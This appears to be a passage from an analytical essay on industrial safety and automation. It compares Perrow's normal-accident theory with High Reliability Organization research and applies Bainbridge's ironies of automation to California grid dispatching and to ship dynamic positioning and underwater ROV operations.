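| | Simple, visible interactions | Complex, hidden interactions |
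|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dam | Nuclear power plant |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly line | University |

A university is complex, but it can find a substitute for an absent teacher or reverse a mistaken decision. If part of a dam gives way, engineers will understand what is happening but be unable to stop it. Only systems in the top right box have failures that people can't understand and don't have enough time to investigate.

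HRO researchers answer that organisations can add slack and backups, like the teams that repeat the arresting-gear settings on an aircraft carrier. How much a backup helps depends on whether it fails independently. Suppose two pumps each fail to start once in 1,000 attempts. If the failures are independent, both fail together about once in a million attempts. If one failure in a hundred has a cause that disables both, the rate rises to about eleven in a million. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes an airliner that lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left out the same seals on each.

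A safety device can also cause an accident. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added as an extra safety feature broke loose in the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. It blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

Perrow's last premise is that a complex, tightly coupled system needs both central and local control, which he thought difficult, and perhaps impossible, for one organisation to provide. Tight coupling calls for central control because events move fast and only people at the top see the whole system, while complexity calls for local control because only operators close to the equipment can make sense of a strange combination of small faults. Karl Weick gave the HRO reply in 1987. He argued that organisations can do both by training everyone in the same assumptions and responses, so that people can act locally and their actions will still fit together.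 This works for emergencies that trainers can foresee, but Perrow was most concerned about those they can't foresee.

From these premises Perrow concluded that accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems are "normal", by which he meant inevitable, though they may be very rare. Where an accident could kill hundreds of people at once, he thought society should abandon the technology, scale it back or redesign it. HRO researchers argue that good organisations can make such accidents rare enough to tolerate, though they have never shown that the accidents are impossible. A few decades of experience cannot settle their claim about how often very rare events happen.

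### Near misses with nuclear weapons

No nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident, so the American nuclear arsenal looks like a success for HRO theory. But in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan found many accidents and near misses in the arsenal's record.

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, fired at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm, which was linked to other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring instead set off the alarm for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. After a call to Duluth revealed the mistake, someone drove onto the runway to stop them.

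Sagan analysed his cases with both theories and judged that Perrow's explained them better. According to *Accidents, Normal*, he added two reasons why safety efforts fail. People in these organisations could handle only part of the information they needed, and the military groups had their own interests to protect. As a result, training was often ineffective, and units failed to learn from accidents or drew the wrong lessons.

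Leveson and colleagues point out that readers can take the same near misses as proof of luck or of robust defences. At Volk Field, the alarm system created a danger that its designers had not imagined, as Perrow would expect, but people on the spot noticed and corrected the mistake, as HRO theory would predict. Counting near misses therefore cannot show which theory is right. Sagan's findings about learning are stronger evidence, because HRO theory clearly predicts that an organisation that protects itself by learning from small failures will not keep drawing the wrong lessons from them.

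### Leveson's objections to both sides

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks both camps have misunderstood the systems they argue about. Leveson and colleagues observe that Perrow's categories do not match accident rates. He puts commercial aircraft, which seldom crash, in his most dangerous group and mining, which has always been dangerous, in a safer one. They also quote a footnote in which Perrow admits that he may have inferred some systems' coupling from how often they had accidents.

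Perrow has a partial answer to the first point. His theory predicts which systems will suffer accidents from unexpected interactions, and he says mines mostly suffer ordinary, preventable failures of single components. Leveson and colleagues also group chemical plants with the manufacturing he considered low-risk, although he classed them as complex and tightly coupled. But his answer makes the theory apply to fewer disasters. By his own account, the Bhopal gas leak, the Chernobyl explosion, the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill were not normal accidents, because people had made large and avoidable mistakes.

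Leveson's group also rejects the argument that complexity makes accidents inevitable. Perrow mostly considers backups as a means of safety, and backups do add complexity, but engineers can often remove a hazard by making the design simpler. For example, they can replace a toxic material with a harmless one, or shape connectors so that nobody can join the wrong pair. How tightly parts depend on each other is usually a design choice too, and engineers choose tight coupling because it is cheaper or more efficient.

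Leveson and colleagues dispute HRO theory, arguing that most of the organisations its founders studied were not tightly coupled in Perrow's sense. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors with limited, controlled handovers, and keeps aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. A carrier in peacetime can delay landings or send aircraft elsewhere. If such systems are safe, their safety is consistent with Perrow's theory and provides little evidence about how to run a system without that slack.

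The rule that even a junior sailor may stop a landing depends on the same slack. Sailors can use this power only to move towards a safe state, and the sky around a carrier is usually empty. At a busy airport, a pilot who abandons a landing may fly into another danger. Leveson and colleagues mention near misses in which a pilot who had abandoned a landing came too close to an aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. Neither the pilot nor the local controller had enough information to prevent these conflicts, so preventing them required new procedures or a different runway layout.

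Their other main objection is that reliability and safety are different properties. In engineering, a component is reliable if it does what its specification requires, under stated conditions, for a given time. Safety is freedom from unacceptable losses, and it depends on how components interact. The Mars Polar Lander crashed in 1999 although every part worked as specified. Its unfolding legs produced a brief signal that the designers had expected. The software treated the signal as evidence of touchdown, as its specification required, and shut off the engines while the craft was still descending.

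This distinction also changes how one describes good operators. HRO researchers praise people who break a rule when following it would cause an accident, which Dulac and colleagues call "unreliable but safe" behaviour. The operators at Three Mile Island were reliable in that they followed their training, but doing so made the accident worse.

Leveson (2026) repeats the distinction in *Safety-III*, a paper on healthcare, with the example of a gun that works equally well in an empty desert and in a crowded shopping centre. She also claims that organisations which followed HRO principles "religiously" have had some of the worst accidents of the past thirty years. Her examples are the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill.

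Two disasters aren't enough evidence for that charge. A company can promote principles in its offices without practising them on a drilling rig, so Leveson must show that these companies practised them. HRO supporters can't reply that these companies were never true HROs, because that would make the definition circular again. Leveson's alternative has a similar weakness. She says that industries with low accident rates use the engineering methods she recommends, but she criticises HRO researchers for inferring good practices from good records in the same way.

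### The best answer for HRO theory

HRO researchers can accept much of this and still defend a useful theory. The objection about reliability is partly about terminology. Roe and Schulman's definition of a reliable service includes safety as well as continuity, so a control room that kept the power on by endangering people would not count as reliable. A dispatcher who breaks a bad rule to save the grid is reliable by this definition. Leveson would call the same dispatcher safe, but the two camps largely agree about what the dispatcher should do.

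But the combined definition hides a conflict between safety and continuous service. Operators can sometimes keep a service safe only by interrupting it, as when a dispatcher cuts off one district to prevent a wider collapse. Leveson would have the organisation decide in advance which losses are unacceptable and how much service it will give up to avoid them. HRM leaves more of that choice to operators at the moment of danger, when they may be under pressure to keep the service going.

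The best answer on coupling is that organisations can loosen it themselves. Perrow writes in *Accidents, Normal* that air traffic control was more tightly coupled before separation rules and narrow routes became technically possible. Those rules create slack only while controllers apply them to every aircraft, every hour. Grid dispatchers create slack when they start a spare generator before they need it. HRO theory can then explain how people maintain the loose coupling that Perrow and Leveson both recommend. This answer gives up the original claim to have refuted Perrow, but I think it strengthens HRO theory.

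Leveson's objection also overlooks the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, which Schulman names among the places where HRO research began. Perrow put nuclear plants in his most dangerous category. The electricity grid is also hard to reconcile with Leveson's objection, since supply must match demand at every moment. Still, one well-run nuclear plant proves little about rare disasters. If two reactors run for forty years without a meltdown, those eighty reactor-years rule out only a meltdown rate above about 4 per cent a year for each reactor, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

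If this answer is right, reliability depends on operators having time, spare resources and a good understanding of the system. An owner who automates the system may reduce all of these without intending to.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The classic argument about what automation does to operators is only five pages long. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote mainly about process industries such as chemicals, with some examples from aircraft. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, defined an irony as a combination of circumstances whose result is "the direct opposite of what might be expected". Her general irony is that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the human operator's contribution may be. She then gives several particular ones:

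- Designers may want to remove operators because people are unreliable, but designers' own errors can be a major source of operating problems.
- A designer who tries to eliminate the operator still leaves the operator the tasks that the designer cannot think how to automate.
- The owner installs an automatic system because it can do the job better than the operator, yet asks the operator to monitor whether it is working effectively.
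- If operators must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods, criteria and a speed they can follow, even when these are not the most efficient.
- Organisations train operators to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence.
- The most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

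Several of these ironies come from the way people gain and lose skill. An experienced operator can move a plant's output smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while a novice makes it swing above and below the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may behave like a novice when taking over. The operator will also struggle to tell whether a bad response comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction. Because people take over mostly when something has gone wrong, they need more skill than usual when they do.

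Knowledge fades in a similar way. Operators learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of her day were relying on people who had learned their skills under manual control, and that later generations of operators could not be expected to have them.

Operators also have a mental picture of the current state of the process and what they expect it to do next. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to build this picture. A supervisor who suddenly has to take over starts without it. Automation can also hide the need to take over, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault keeps the readings steady until it can no longer compensate.

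Automation can still improve performance when people have too much to do, because handing part of the work to a machine can leave them more attention for the rest. Bainbridge cites simulator research by Ephrath and Young in which people controlled a single simple process better by hand, but an autopilot improved performance in a complex cockpit.

By the same reasoning, she suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if the owner rejects that idea. A simulator can only reproduce faults that someone has imagined, so for extreme situations she advised trainers to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She also recommended that the system shut itself down when doing so is simple and cheap. The irony about monitoring remains, because an operator who can't follow a computer's reasoning can judge only whether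 its decisions look acceptable.

### Two software changes at the California grid operator

CAISO, the grid operator where Roe and Schulman developed their theory, later automated much of its dispatchers' work. Schulman described two of the changes in a 2015 talk at a NASA workshop.

CAISO adopted the first, the Real-Time Market Application (RTMA), in 2004. Every five minutes the program searched for the cheapest way to correct the imbalance between supply and demand, and sent instructions to power stations. In its 2005 assessment of the program, CAISO said RTMA was meant to reduce how often, and how far, dispatchers had to use their own judgement or intervene.

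Some of the program's early errors were obvious. It once dispatched five million megawatts, more than 150 times California's average load during the 2001 crisis. Later errors were harder to notice, and operators could no longer understand the reasons for some of the program's instructions. Those instructions also became more volatile, and many power station operators complained.

The dispatchers worked around the program by changing the demand forecast it used. For example, if the forecast was 30,000 megawatts and a dispatcher could see that the program's plan would leave the grid 200 megawatts short, the dispatcher could enter 30,200 megawatts and get the extra power without having to find out why the program had gone wrong. Software engineers later used these workarounds to tune the program.

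In this way, operators kept some control over a program they could no longer follow. But the practice also creates problems that are easy to overlook. Once dispatchers adjust a forecast to influence the software, their colleagues can no longer use it to learn what anyone expects demand to be. If the engineers correct the program while dispatchers keep adding their 200 megawatts, the two corrections together produce a new error.

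The second change, Market Redesign and Technology Upgrade (MRTU), went much further. It automated a market in which companies traded electricity a day ahead, and it involved power station owners and local utilities as well as CAISO. One part of the software continuously estimated the condition of the whole grid, and another scheduled power stations. The software also calculated prices at about 3,000 points on the network.

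Designers turned contingencies that operators had worked out into "if … then" rules. Schulman calls this substitutional automation because it aimed to replace operators' real-time thinking, whereas supplementary automation would have supported it. The software took in information from operators but could not respond, as they could, to situations the rules did not cover. CAISO also introduced the whole system at once. Starting with one part would have let operators return to the old method if that part failed.

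Operators told Schulman that the new system left them with very little to spare. One said it "squeezes every megawatt out of the system", so they had nothing left to help with unless they cut into their reserves. Another said that a one-megawatt difference, which no operator could detect, could now matter a great deal. On a grid carrying 30,000 megawatts, that is about 0.003 per cent. The system responded faster than before, but operators needed longer to find the cause of a bad instruction.

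Project managers had expected the control room operators to make the system work with extra effort. One operator agreed that they had, but said the effort went on too long and took far too much attention. The managers could therefore count the launch as a success even though it was using up attention the operators needed for the rest of the grid.

Schulman observed the purpose of the software, the workarounds and what operators said about their work. His explanation goes beyond these observations. He argues that operators lose their frame of reference when transactions become faster and more complex, and that programs which optimise cost tend to remove the margins that absorb errors. He also thinks the change itself pushed operators towards the precursor zone, which often comes before a serious failure. In terms of the performance modes, they had fewer options while volatility stayed high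 or grew.

The explanation fits the operators' comments, and RTMA closely matches Bainbridge's irony about computers that decide in ways people cannot follow. But in his talk Schulman does not compare power cuts, reserve shortages or bandwidth breaches before and after either change, or say how many operators shared the views he quotes. Some of the trouble may have been temporary, since engineers improved RTMA. The cases are good evidence that automation can take away operators' understanding and spare capacity, but much weaker evidence that it made California's electricity less reliable.

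### When automation helps and when it threatens reliability

Schulman does not oppose automation. He ends with two propositions about the conditions in which it helps or harms:

- Automation improves reliability when there are few variables to control, when control must be fast and feedback is fast too, and when the inputs and the system itself vary little.
- Automation puts reliability at risk when there are many variables to control, when the inputs or the state of the system vary a lot, and when people need experience and judgement to predict what the system will do.

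Both rest on the idea that the speed of an action should match the speed of the judgement it needs. Software should act at once when a person would be too slow to reach safety, and some other actions should slow down so that people can think about them. Frequent small actions can also be safer than a few large ones, because each error does less damage and the next action can correct it. This works only if someone or something detects an error before it spreads. If a new instruction arrives every five minutes, an operator who needs twenty minutes to diagnose a bad one will receive four more before finishing.

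The emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor is an easy case for automation. Instruments compare a few readings with fixed limits, and if one passes its limit, control rods drop into the core and stop the chain reaction. The physics hardly changes from day to day. Bainbridge likewise considers a reliable automatic response necessary, whatever it costs, for failures that develop within a few seconds.

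Three Mile Island shows how few situations the easy case covers. Stopping the chain reaction is simple, but the core still needs cooling afterwards. The operators had to work out what was happening from misleading readings, and they wrongly cut back the emergency pumps. Software that blocked this would have prevented much of the damage, but an engineer who wants to lock the pumps on has to be sure that no other emergency will require operators to stop them.

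One o'clock on the invented hot day is a hard case, because the dispatcher had many generators and lines to weigh while the wildfire and the swings in demand kept changing the problem. Rules based on past emergencies will cover some of this, but perhaps not the particular combination. All the conditions in the second proposition hold, so Schulman would expect a program that replaces the dispatchers to put the supply at risk. But he drew his propositions partly from a control room that faces days like this, so the case illustrates them but isn't an independent test.

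The simulator research that Bainbridge cites is more independent, but it seems to contradict the propositions. The autopilot helped in the complex cockpit and was a disadvantage with the single simple process. The results fit better if one applies the propositions to the task the machine takes over rather than to the whole job. Holding an aircraft steady involves few variables even when the pilot's other work is complicated, and handing it over frees the pilot to deal with the rest. MRTU took over a much larger share of the judgement. This reading does not explain why manual control was better for the simple process, where the operator's involvement may have mattered more than the small amount of work saved.

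The need for human judgement also changes as software improves. If a program learns to predict demand better than any dispatcher, that part of the work no longer meets Schulman's third condition for risk. The owner will still need a person or another system to recognise when the prediction is wrong, and if it is a person, Bainbridge's doubts about monitoring apply.

The propositions are least helpful when control must be very fast and conditions also vary a lot. A single protective relay, which disconnects an overloaded power line within a fraction of a second, is an easy case. But the power then flows through other lines and may overload them, so their relays disconnect them too. The grid can collapse even when every relay works as specified, much as working parts caused the Mars Polar Lander to crash. Dispatchers can't intervene between one relay and the next, so people have to prevent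 the cascade beforehand, by keeping enough spare capacity on the lines or by designing the grid to split into sections that can survive alone.

If designers can't provide such protection, an operator can do little. Bainbridge wrote that when a process can fail too fast for people to respond and no reliable automatic response is possible, nobody should build it if the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Perrow argued differently and was more pessimistic about engineering, but he gave the same advice for systems of this kind.

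## Underwater robots and ships that hold their own position

On a ship that services offshore oil wells, an operator on the bridge often watches the computer that holds the ship in place while pilots in another control room steer an underwater robot that turns valves and inspects equipment on the seabed. Ingrid Bouwer Utne and Ingrid Schjølberg, marine technologists at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, worked with Roe to apply HRM to both jobs in *High reliability management and control operator risks in autonomous marine systems* (2019). They wanted to find out which risks operators have to manage in real time as the machine takes over more of the work.

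### What the two crews do

Pilots steer a remotely operated vehicle (ROV) through a cable. The smallest ROVs weigh a few kilograms and are used for little except inspection, while the largest weigh up to five tonnes and can work 6,000 metres down. *Study of the Advantages and Disadvantages of Shore-Based ROV Inspections and Operations* (Thieme, Grøtli and colleagues, 2025), a report for Norway's offshore safety regulator, describes the usual crew. One pilot steers the vehicle and keeps its cable from catching on the structure, and another works its mechanical arms. An inspector sits with them and directs them to the places that need a closer look. Ships often have two ROVs in the water, so a supervisor makes sure the crews do not tangle their cables.

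The ship stays above the work by dynamic positioning (DP), the computer control that also holds the supply ship beside its platform. The computer estimates the ship's position and movement from satellite receivers, motion sensors and other instruments, and filters out the motion of individual waves. It then works out the total force the ship needs and divides it among the thrusters. ROV pilots can ask for small moves. The US government's NOAA Ocean Exploration programme gives the example of shifting the ship ten metres to the east.

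The DP operator chooses the position, heading and limits, and then mostly monitors the system. In *Human Reliability and the Impact of Control Function Allocation*, Hogenboom, Rokseth and colleagues describe two ways for the operator to take over. A joystick lets the operator set the total force while the computer still divides it among the thrusters. Separate levers for each thruster let the operator divide the force as well.

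A ship can lose its position by drift-off or drive-off. In a drift-off, the thrusters deliver too little force, perhaps after a power failure, and wind and current carry the ship away. In a drive-off, the thrusters push the ship out of place, often because the computer is acting on a wrong signal. A drifting ship needs more thrust, whereas in a drive-off the operator first has to take control of the thrusters from the computer. Crews can guard against drift-off by working on the downwind side of a platform, but a drive-off may push the ship in any direction.

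Both are rare on ships with good backup systems. The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations shipping agency, sorts DP ships into three classes. A class 1 ship may lose position after a single failure. A class 2 ship should keep its position if any one active component fails, and a class 3 ship should do so even if fire or flooding disables a whole compartment. For ships in classes 2 and 3, Hogenboom and colleagues cite a rate of 2.9 losses of position per 100,000 hours of DP operation between 1993 and 2009. At that rate, an operator who spent 1,000 hours a year at the console could expect one loss of position in about 34 years.

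When a ship does lose position, the operator has very little time. A supply ship beside a platform may have only a few metres to spare, which leaves seconds to respond. In drilling and some other operations, the ship has 40 to 100 metres of room, and the operator often has 30 to 60 seconds to notice the problem, understand it and act.

### Levels of autonomy and an objection to them

*NTNU Centre for Autonomous Marine Operations and Systems* (Utne, 2017), a talk that covered the study before its publication, used a four-level scale of autonomy. Its examples include autonomous underwater vehicles (AUVs), which travel without a cable or a pilot.

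| Level | Division of work | Marine example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Automatic operation, or remote control | A person directs every function, though designers have preprogrammed some of them | ROV repairing subsea equipment |
| 2. Management by consent | The system recommends actions and asks the person at important points | DP; AUV inspection with a support ship |
| 3. Management by exception | The system acts by itself where people would be too slow, and the person can override it | DP; control of a ship's energy supply |
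| 4. Highly autonomous operation | The system plans and replans its own mission, and the person may only receive reports | AUV surveying the ocean without a support ship |

DP appears twice because its level depends on which function the computer is performing and how the operator has set it up. Utne and colleagues argue that some of DP's control functions count as autonomous even with a crew on board. Hogenboom and colleagues put DP at level 5 on a different, eight-level scale because the computer usually acts before informing the operator. Readers therefore need to know both the scale and the function to interpret a level.

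*A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS* (Rødseth and Wennersberg, 2023) objects to using a scale of autonomy for maritime autonomous surface ships (MASS). It calls a process autonomous if people can trust the automation to control it without help under certain conditions. A process is therefore either autonomous or not, and this can change with its surroundings. A ship's autopilot is autonomous on an empty sea but only automatic in waters with obstacles, where an officer has to keep checking that the course is safe. If the owner adds a radar that warns the officer early enough, the autopilot becomes autonomous again.

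They express "early enough" as a condition on two times:

*T*<sub>DL</sub> > *T*<sub>MR</sub>

*T*<sub>MR</sub> is the longest time the operator needs to understand the situation and take control. *T*<sub>DL</sub> is the shortest period over which the automation can reliably predict that it will not need the operator. If the crew were asleep and needed 20 minutes to respond, the automation would have to predict trouble more than 20 minutes ahead. If an operator needs 45 seconds and the automation can give only 20 seconds' warning, someone has to watch it continuously. DP beside a platform will often need continuous watching, since a ship can lose its position with almost no warning.

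A designer can learn much more from the condition than from a level, but the condition is hard to check in the most dangerous cases. A computer that accepts a faulty position signal as good will also predict that it does not need help. Rødseth and Wennersberg concede that critics may find nothing fundamentally new in their definitions, since many existing scales already describe the operator's part in control.

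Their objection is strongest against using one level to describe a whole machine. It applies less to Utne and colleagues, because they found that the level can change during a single operation.

### Several operational states in one operation

According to Utne's talk, the team reviewed the literature, studied incident reports and used accident modelling methods. In autumn 2016 they observed and interviewed people aboard a subsea intervention vessel in the North Sea. They then compared ROV and DP work in normal, disrupted and failed operation.

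| | ROV, level 1 | DP, levels 2 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Normal** | The ROV inspects and repairs equipment all year round, sometimes while oil and gas production is stopped | The ship keeps its position |
| **Disrupted** | The crew abandons the mission, which costs ship time, and more if production is stopped | Alarms occur, and the crew may abandon the mission at a similar cost in ship time |
| **Failed** | Major damage to the ROV or the subsea equipment ends the mission until after extensive repairs | The ship drifts or drives off, and may lose its ROVs or hit the platform |

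The ROV is the simpler machine, though it does complicated work in difficult conditions. Its failures mostly damage the vehicle and the equipment it is working on, while a DP failure can destroy the ROV and endanger people on the platform. ROV pilots can often stop work and think when something goes wrong, which a DP operator, like a grid dispatcher, can't do.

Utne and colleagues' main finding is that the work passes through several operational states across two or three levels of autonomy, and that each state has significantly different risks to manage in real time. An owner who assesses only the risks of "DP at level 3" therefore leaves out the risks of the other states.

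In the talk, Utne also suggests that operators of more autonomous systems may misjudge situations less often, because they make fewer of the decisions, but may become complacent and miss early signs of a serious problem. HRM links misjudgement with just-in-time mode and complacency with just-in-case mode. Automation that smooths out disturbances can make volatile conditions feel calm, so the operator may behave as if in just-in-case mode when the ship is already close to its limits.

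Whether an owner gains from the trade depends on how large each effect is. Suppose operators handle 100 disturbances a year by hand and get 1 per cent of them wrong, so there is one failure a year. A new system then deals with 96 and leaves four for the operators. If they now get a quarter of those wrong because they are out of practice or not paying attention, there is still one failure a year. The talk gives no such rates, so the trade remains a plausible hypothesis.

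Thieme and colleagues take a related point from the 2019 paper and call it the paper's "core contradiction". More automation reduces the demands on the operator in normal operation, but when something unforeseen happens, those demands suddenly become very high. Bainbridge had reached nearly the same conclusion in 1983. The agreement makes the point more credible for ships, but it also means that the point could be reached without HRM.

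The study uses qualitative evidence from two cases, so it cannot show that operators who change modes well have fewer accidents. It was also not an independent test of HRM, because Roe helped to create the framework and the team used it to analyse what they saw. It does give designers a reason to list the states an operation can pass through, including those in which the computer is doing less than usual, and ask what could go wrong in each.

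### From calm weather to a lost position

The following example is invented. A ship is holding its position 50 metres from a platform while its ROV works on a subsea valve. The DP computer uses two satellite receivers and an acoustic beacon on the seabed.

| Time | Conditions | State | Level | Performance mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 02.00 | Calm sea, thrusters at 20 per cent | Normal | 3 | Just-in-case |
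| 03.00 | Shifting gusts, thrusters at up to 60 per cent | Normal | 2 | Just-in-time |
| 03.30 | A generator fails and one thruster stops | Disrupted | 2 | Just-for-now |
| 03.36 | Wrong position signal, ship drives towards the platform | Failed | 3, then 1 | None, then just-this-way |

At two o'clock the operator has plenty of spare power and three position signals that agree. But the two satellite receivers depend on the same correction service, so a fault there would affect both. A careful operator would use the quiet hour to add another kind of signal, such as a laser that measures the distance to the platform, rather than become complacent because the three readings look good.

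By three o'clock the wind is changing direction from one gust to the next. The operator still has several good options, such as starting another generator, turning the bow into the wind or asking the pilots to bring up the ROV. The system recommends a new heading and the operator approves it. The main risk is misjudgement, such as a turn that swings the stern towards the platform.

At half past three the failed generator leaves the ship with just enough thrust to hold its position and none in reserve. Many ships carry operating guidelines for each activity, which, according to Professional Mariner, show operators when they can and cannot switch control modes. Such guidelines can also specify when to stop work, and here they call for the ship to leave. But the ROV is attached to the valve, and its pilots ask for ten minutes to release it. The operator agrees. This may be reasonable because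 leaving at once could damage the valve, but the ship can no longer cope with another failure.

Six minutes later the correction service fails. Both satellite receivers now show the ship sliding away from the platform, and because they agree, the computer rejects the accurate acoustic signal. It then drives the ship towards the platform to correct a drift that is not happening. The operator sees the thrusters speed up although the wind has not strengthened. For a few seconds nothing on the screen fits a familiar pattern, so the operator is outside all four performance modes.

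Whether the ship hits the platform depends on how quickly the operator reverses the thrust. If the ship accelerates at 0.03 metres per second squared, it travels ½ × 0.03 × *t*² metres in *t* seconds. With equal thrust in reverse, it needs the same distance again to stop. If the operator reverses the thrust after 40 seconds, the ship stops after 48 metres, two metres short of the platform, but after 45 seconds it needs about 61 metres and hits the platform.

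When the operator takes the joystick, the ship's automation drops from level 3 to level 1. The operator orders everyone to stop work and follow the emergency plan. High reliability research calls this "just-this-way" mode, in which safety depends on everyone complying, so the plan fails if the pilots of the remotely operated vehicles (ROVs) stay to save their tools.

The example also shows a difficulty in applying HRM to a ship instead of the grid. Grid dispatchers often have minutes or hours to notice a change of mode, but this operator goes from "just-for-now" to "just-this-way" mode in under a minute. Most of the useful decisions came earlier, when the operator could still add a position signal or refuse the extra ten minutes.

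### Unsafe switches between levels

Taking the joystick can be dangerous, because the person and the computer exchange duties at that moment. *A systems-theoretic approach to hazard identification of marine systems with dynamic autonomy* (2020) proposes a way to find such dangers before they occur, based on system-theoretic process analysis, a method Leveson developed. Analysts map who controls what, then ask of each command what would happen if someone gave it wrongly, at the wrong time or not at all. The paper extends these questions to commands that change the level of autonomy.

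The case study is an ROV with four operating modes at different levels. For each switch between modes, the analysts specify which responsibilities pass between the pilot and the controller, and what information each needs about the situation for the switch to succeed. They also identify the events that should trigger a switch. An earlier paper, *A Review of Hazard Identification Techniques for Autonomous Operations in Norwegian Aquaculture* (Yang, Utne and Thieme, 2018), considers a fish-farm inspection ROV with three modes.

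Suppose an ROV is holding itself still against a strong current and the pilot switches to manual control. The controller stops pushing against the current, and a pilot who did not know how hard it was pushing may let the vehicle drift into a nearby structure. Neither the pilot nor the controller has made an error within its own mode. The analysis would lead to a requirement that the screen show the current and the thrust before the pilot takes over, or that the controller reduce its thrust gradually.

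This method can uncover hazards that people overlook, but it does not show how often such switches go wrong. DP operators have reported some real cases. *Sensemaking in high-risk situations* (2019), a study of the challenges they face, includes an accident investigator's account of an operator who was unsure how the system handled a change from a mode in which the ship turns with the weather to one in which it holds a fixed position. Other operators changed mode by accident when they leaned over the push-buttons or put something on them. A cover could prevent the accidental changes, but an operator who does not know what a mode does needs better training or a clearer display.

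### What DP operators understand about the system

Hogenboom and colleagues studied the problem using a DP manual, observations in simulators and interviews with four people with at least 15 years' experience each. They conclude that operators know too little about what the computer is doing. For example, the computer may reject a sensor and report this on a screen that operators have to click through several pages to reach. Operators often monitor for six hours at a stretch, and sometimes for a full twelve-hour shift, in conditions the article describes as "99% boredom and 1% panic".

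Training does not fully make up for this. Norwegian operators need a certificate, but the same one covers every kind of DP work, and the authorities do not require retraining. Companies commonly use table-top exercises, which make people more aware of the risks but give them no practice at the controls.

Hogenboom and colleagues then tried to estimate how likely an operator is to fail to prevent or recover from a loss of position. Their method starts with an error probability of 0.01 and multiplies it by a factor for each condition that makes the task harder or easier. They used 50 for lack of time, 25 for the stress of danger, 15 for limited experience and training, 50 for poor displays and 10 for commercial pressure on safety. Good teamwork halved the result, and the remaining factors were 1:

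0.01 × 50 × 25 × 15 × 50 × 10 × 0.5 = 46,875

A probability can't exceed 1, so the article sets the result to 1 and concludes that an operator cannot count as a barrier against loss of position. That is too strong as a general statement, because operators failed to recover in some of the incidents the article discusses, which implies that they succeeded in others. With these inputs, the method also cannot distinguish a well-trained crew with a minute to act from a poorly trained one with seconds, because even the milder values the article allows for time, stress and training (10, 5 and 5) give a result of 625, far above 1. As the article acknowledges, its results are mainly qualitative, and they are more useful as a list of what to improve.

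Interviews about real incidents give a better idea of what operators face. For *Understanding Human Decision Making During Critical Incidents in Dynamic Positioning*, Sorensen, Øvergård and Martinsen interviewed 13 experienced operators using the Critical Decision Method, a technique from Klein's research on experts. The thesis *Characteristics of critical incidents in dynamic positioning*, which also drew on 13 operators, grouped their accounts under situation awareness, experience, decision strategy, and the relation between people and automation.

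*Sensemaking in high-risk situations* cites research by Martinsen in which 19 incidents were unexpected and five were of a kind the operator had never met before. It gives the total as 42, but the thesis reports 24. If both refer to the same interviews, the unexpected share could be 45 per cent or nearly 80 per cent, depending on which total is correct. Either share would be high for people with this much experience, but the interviewers asked about critical incidents, so neither shows how often surprises occur in ordinary work.

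Two ship's captains raise similar concerns. Fiander, in *Are DPOs overconfident in the technology?*, asks whether reliable equipment leaves dynamic positioning operators less prepared than they could be. Gutierrez (2026), in *When seconds count*, writes that many dynamic positioning incidents still result from technical faults combined with operational pressure and human factors.

Hogenboom and colleagues recommend realistic simulator training and displays that show the system's limits and reasoning. They also discuss automation that hands control back to the operator at set intervals, which resembles Bainbridge's advice to work by hand for part of each shift. Better displays are little help when operators have only seconds to respond. Hogenboom and colleagues recommend that companies either avoid such operations or install an automatic response to drift-off and drive-off.

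### Piloting ROVs from shore

Companies are now moving ROV crews to remote operation centres (ROCs) on land. Thieme and colleagues at the Norwegian research institute SINTEF found that shore-based control of ROVs from crewed ships has become common practice in Norway. Companies are also testing ROVs that work from crewless vessels or are kept in "garages" on the seabed. IKM Subsea ran the first commercial operation of a large garage-based ROV from shore in 2017, and by 2024 Saipem had reported keeping one underwater for 167 days. Conventional operations still make up an estimated 90 to 99 per cent of the work on the Norwegian shelf.

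Supervising from shore saves travel as well as money. Offshore's *ROV operations advancing through remote execution and newbuild investment* describes a job at the Idun Nord field that the contractor DeepOcean supervised from Haugesund, Norway. A shift supervisor and an engineer, who would normally have spent 14 days at sea, finished the work in one 12-hour shift on land.

People who work on land should also be better rested, and experts can join only when the crew needs them. But a crew that no longer works in one room loses some of its shared understanding of what is happening. An inspector on a ship can point at the pilot's screen, while one on land may get blurred or delayed video and notice a crack only after the ROV has left. Three eight-hour shifts mean more handovers than two twelve-hour ones. Pilots may also work on several sites in one day, and could confuse them or miss something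 that a person who knew the site would notice.

Thieme and colleagues warn that coordination is harder when one ROV crew works from shore and others work from the ship, because the crews on the ship can talk to each other far more easily. The Idun Nord job had a similar arrangement, with a second ROV controlled from a vessel in the field. In the worst case, a misunderstanding could lead someone to open the wrong valve.

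The data link is a new source of volatility. Interviewees told SINTEF that precise handling depends critically on how much the link's delay varies. If an ROV moves at half a metre per second and the picture is 0.2 seconds late, the vehicle is ten centimetres ahead of where the pilot sees it. A pilot can learn to allow for that gap if it stays constant, but not if the delay jumps to one second and the gap grows to half a metre.

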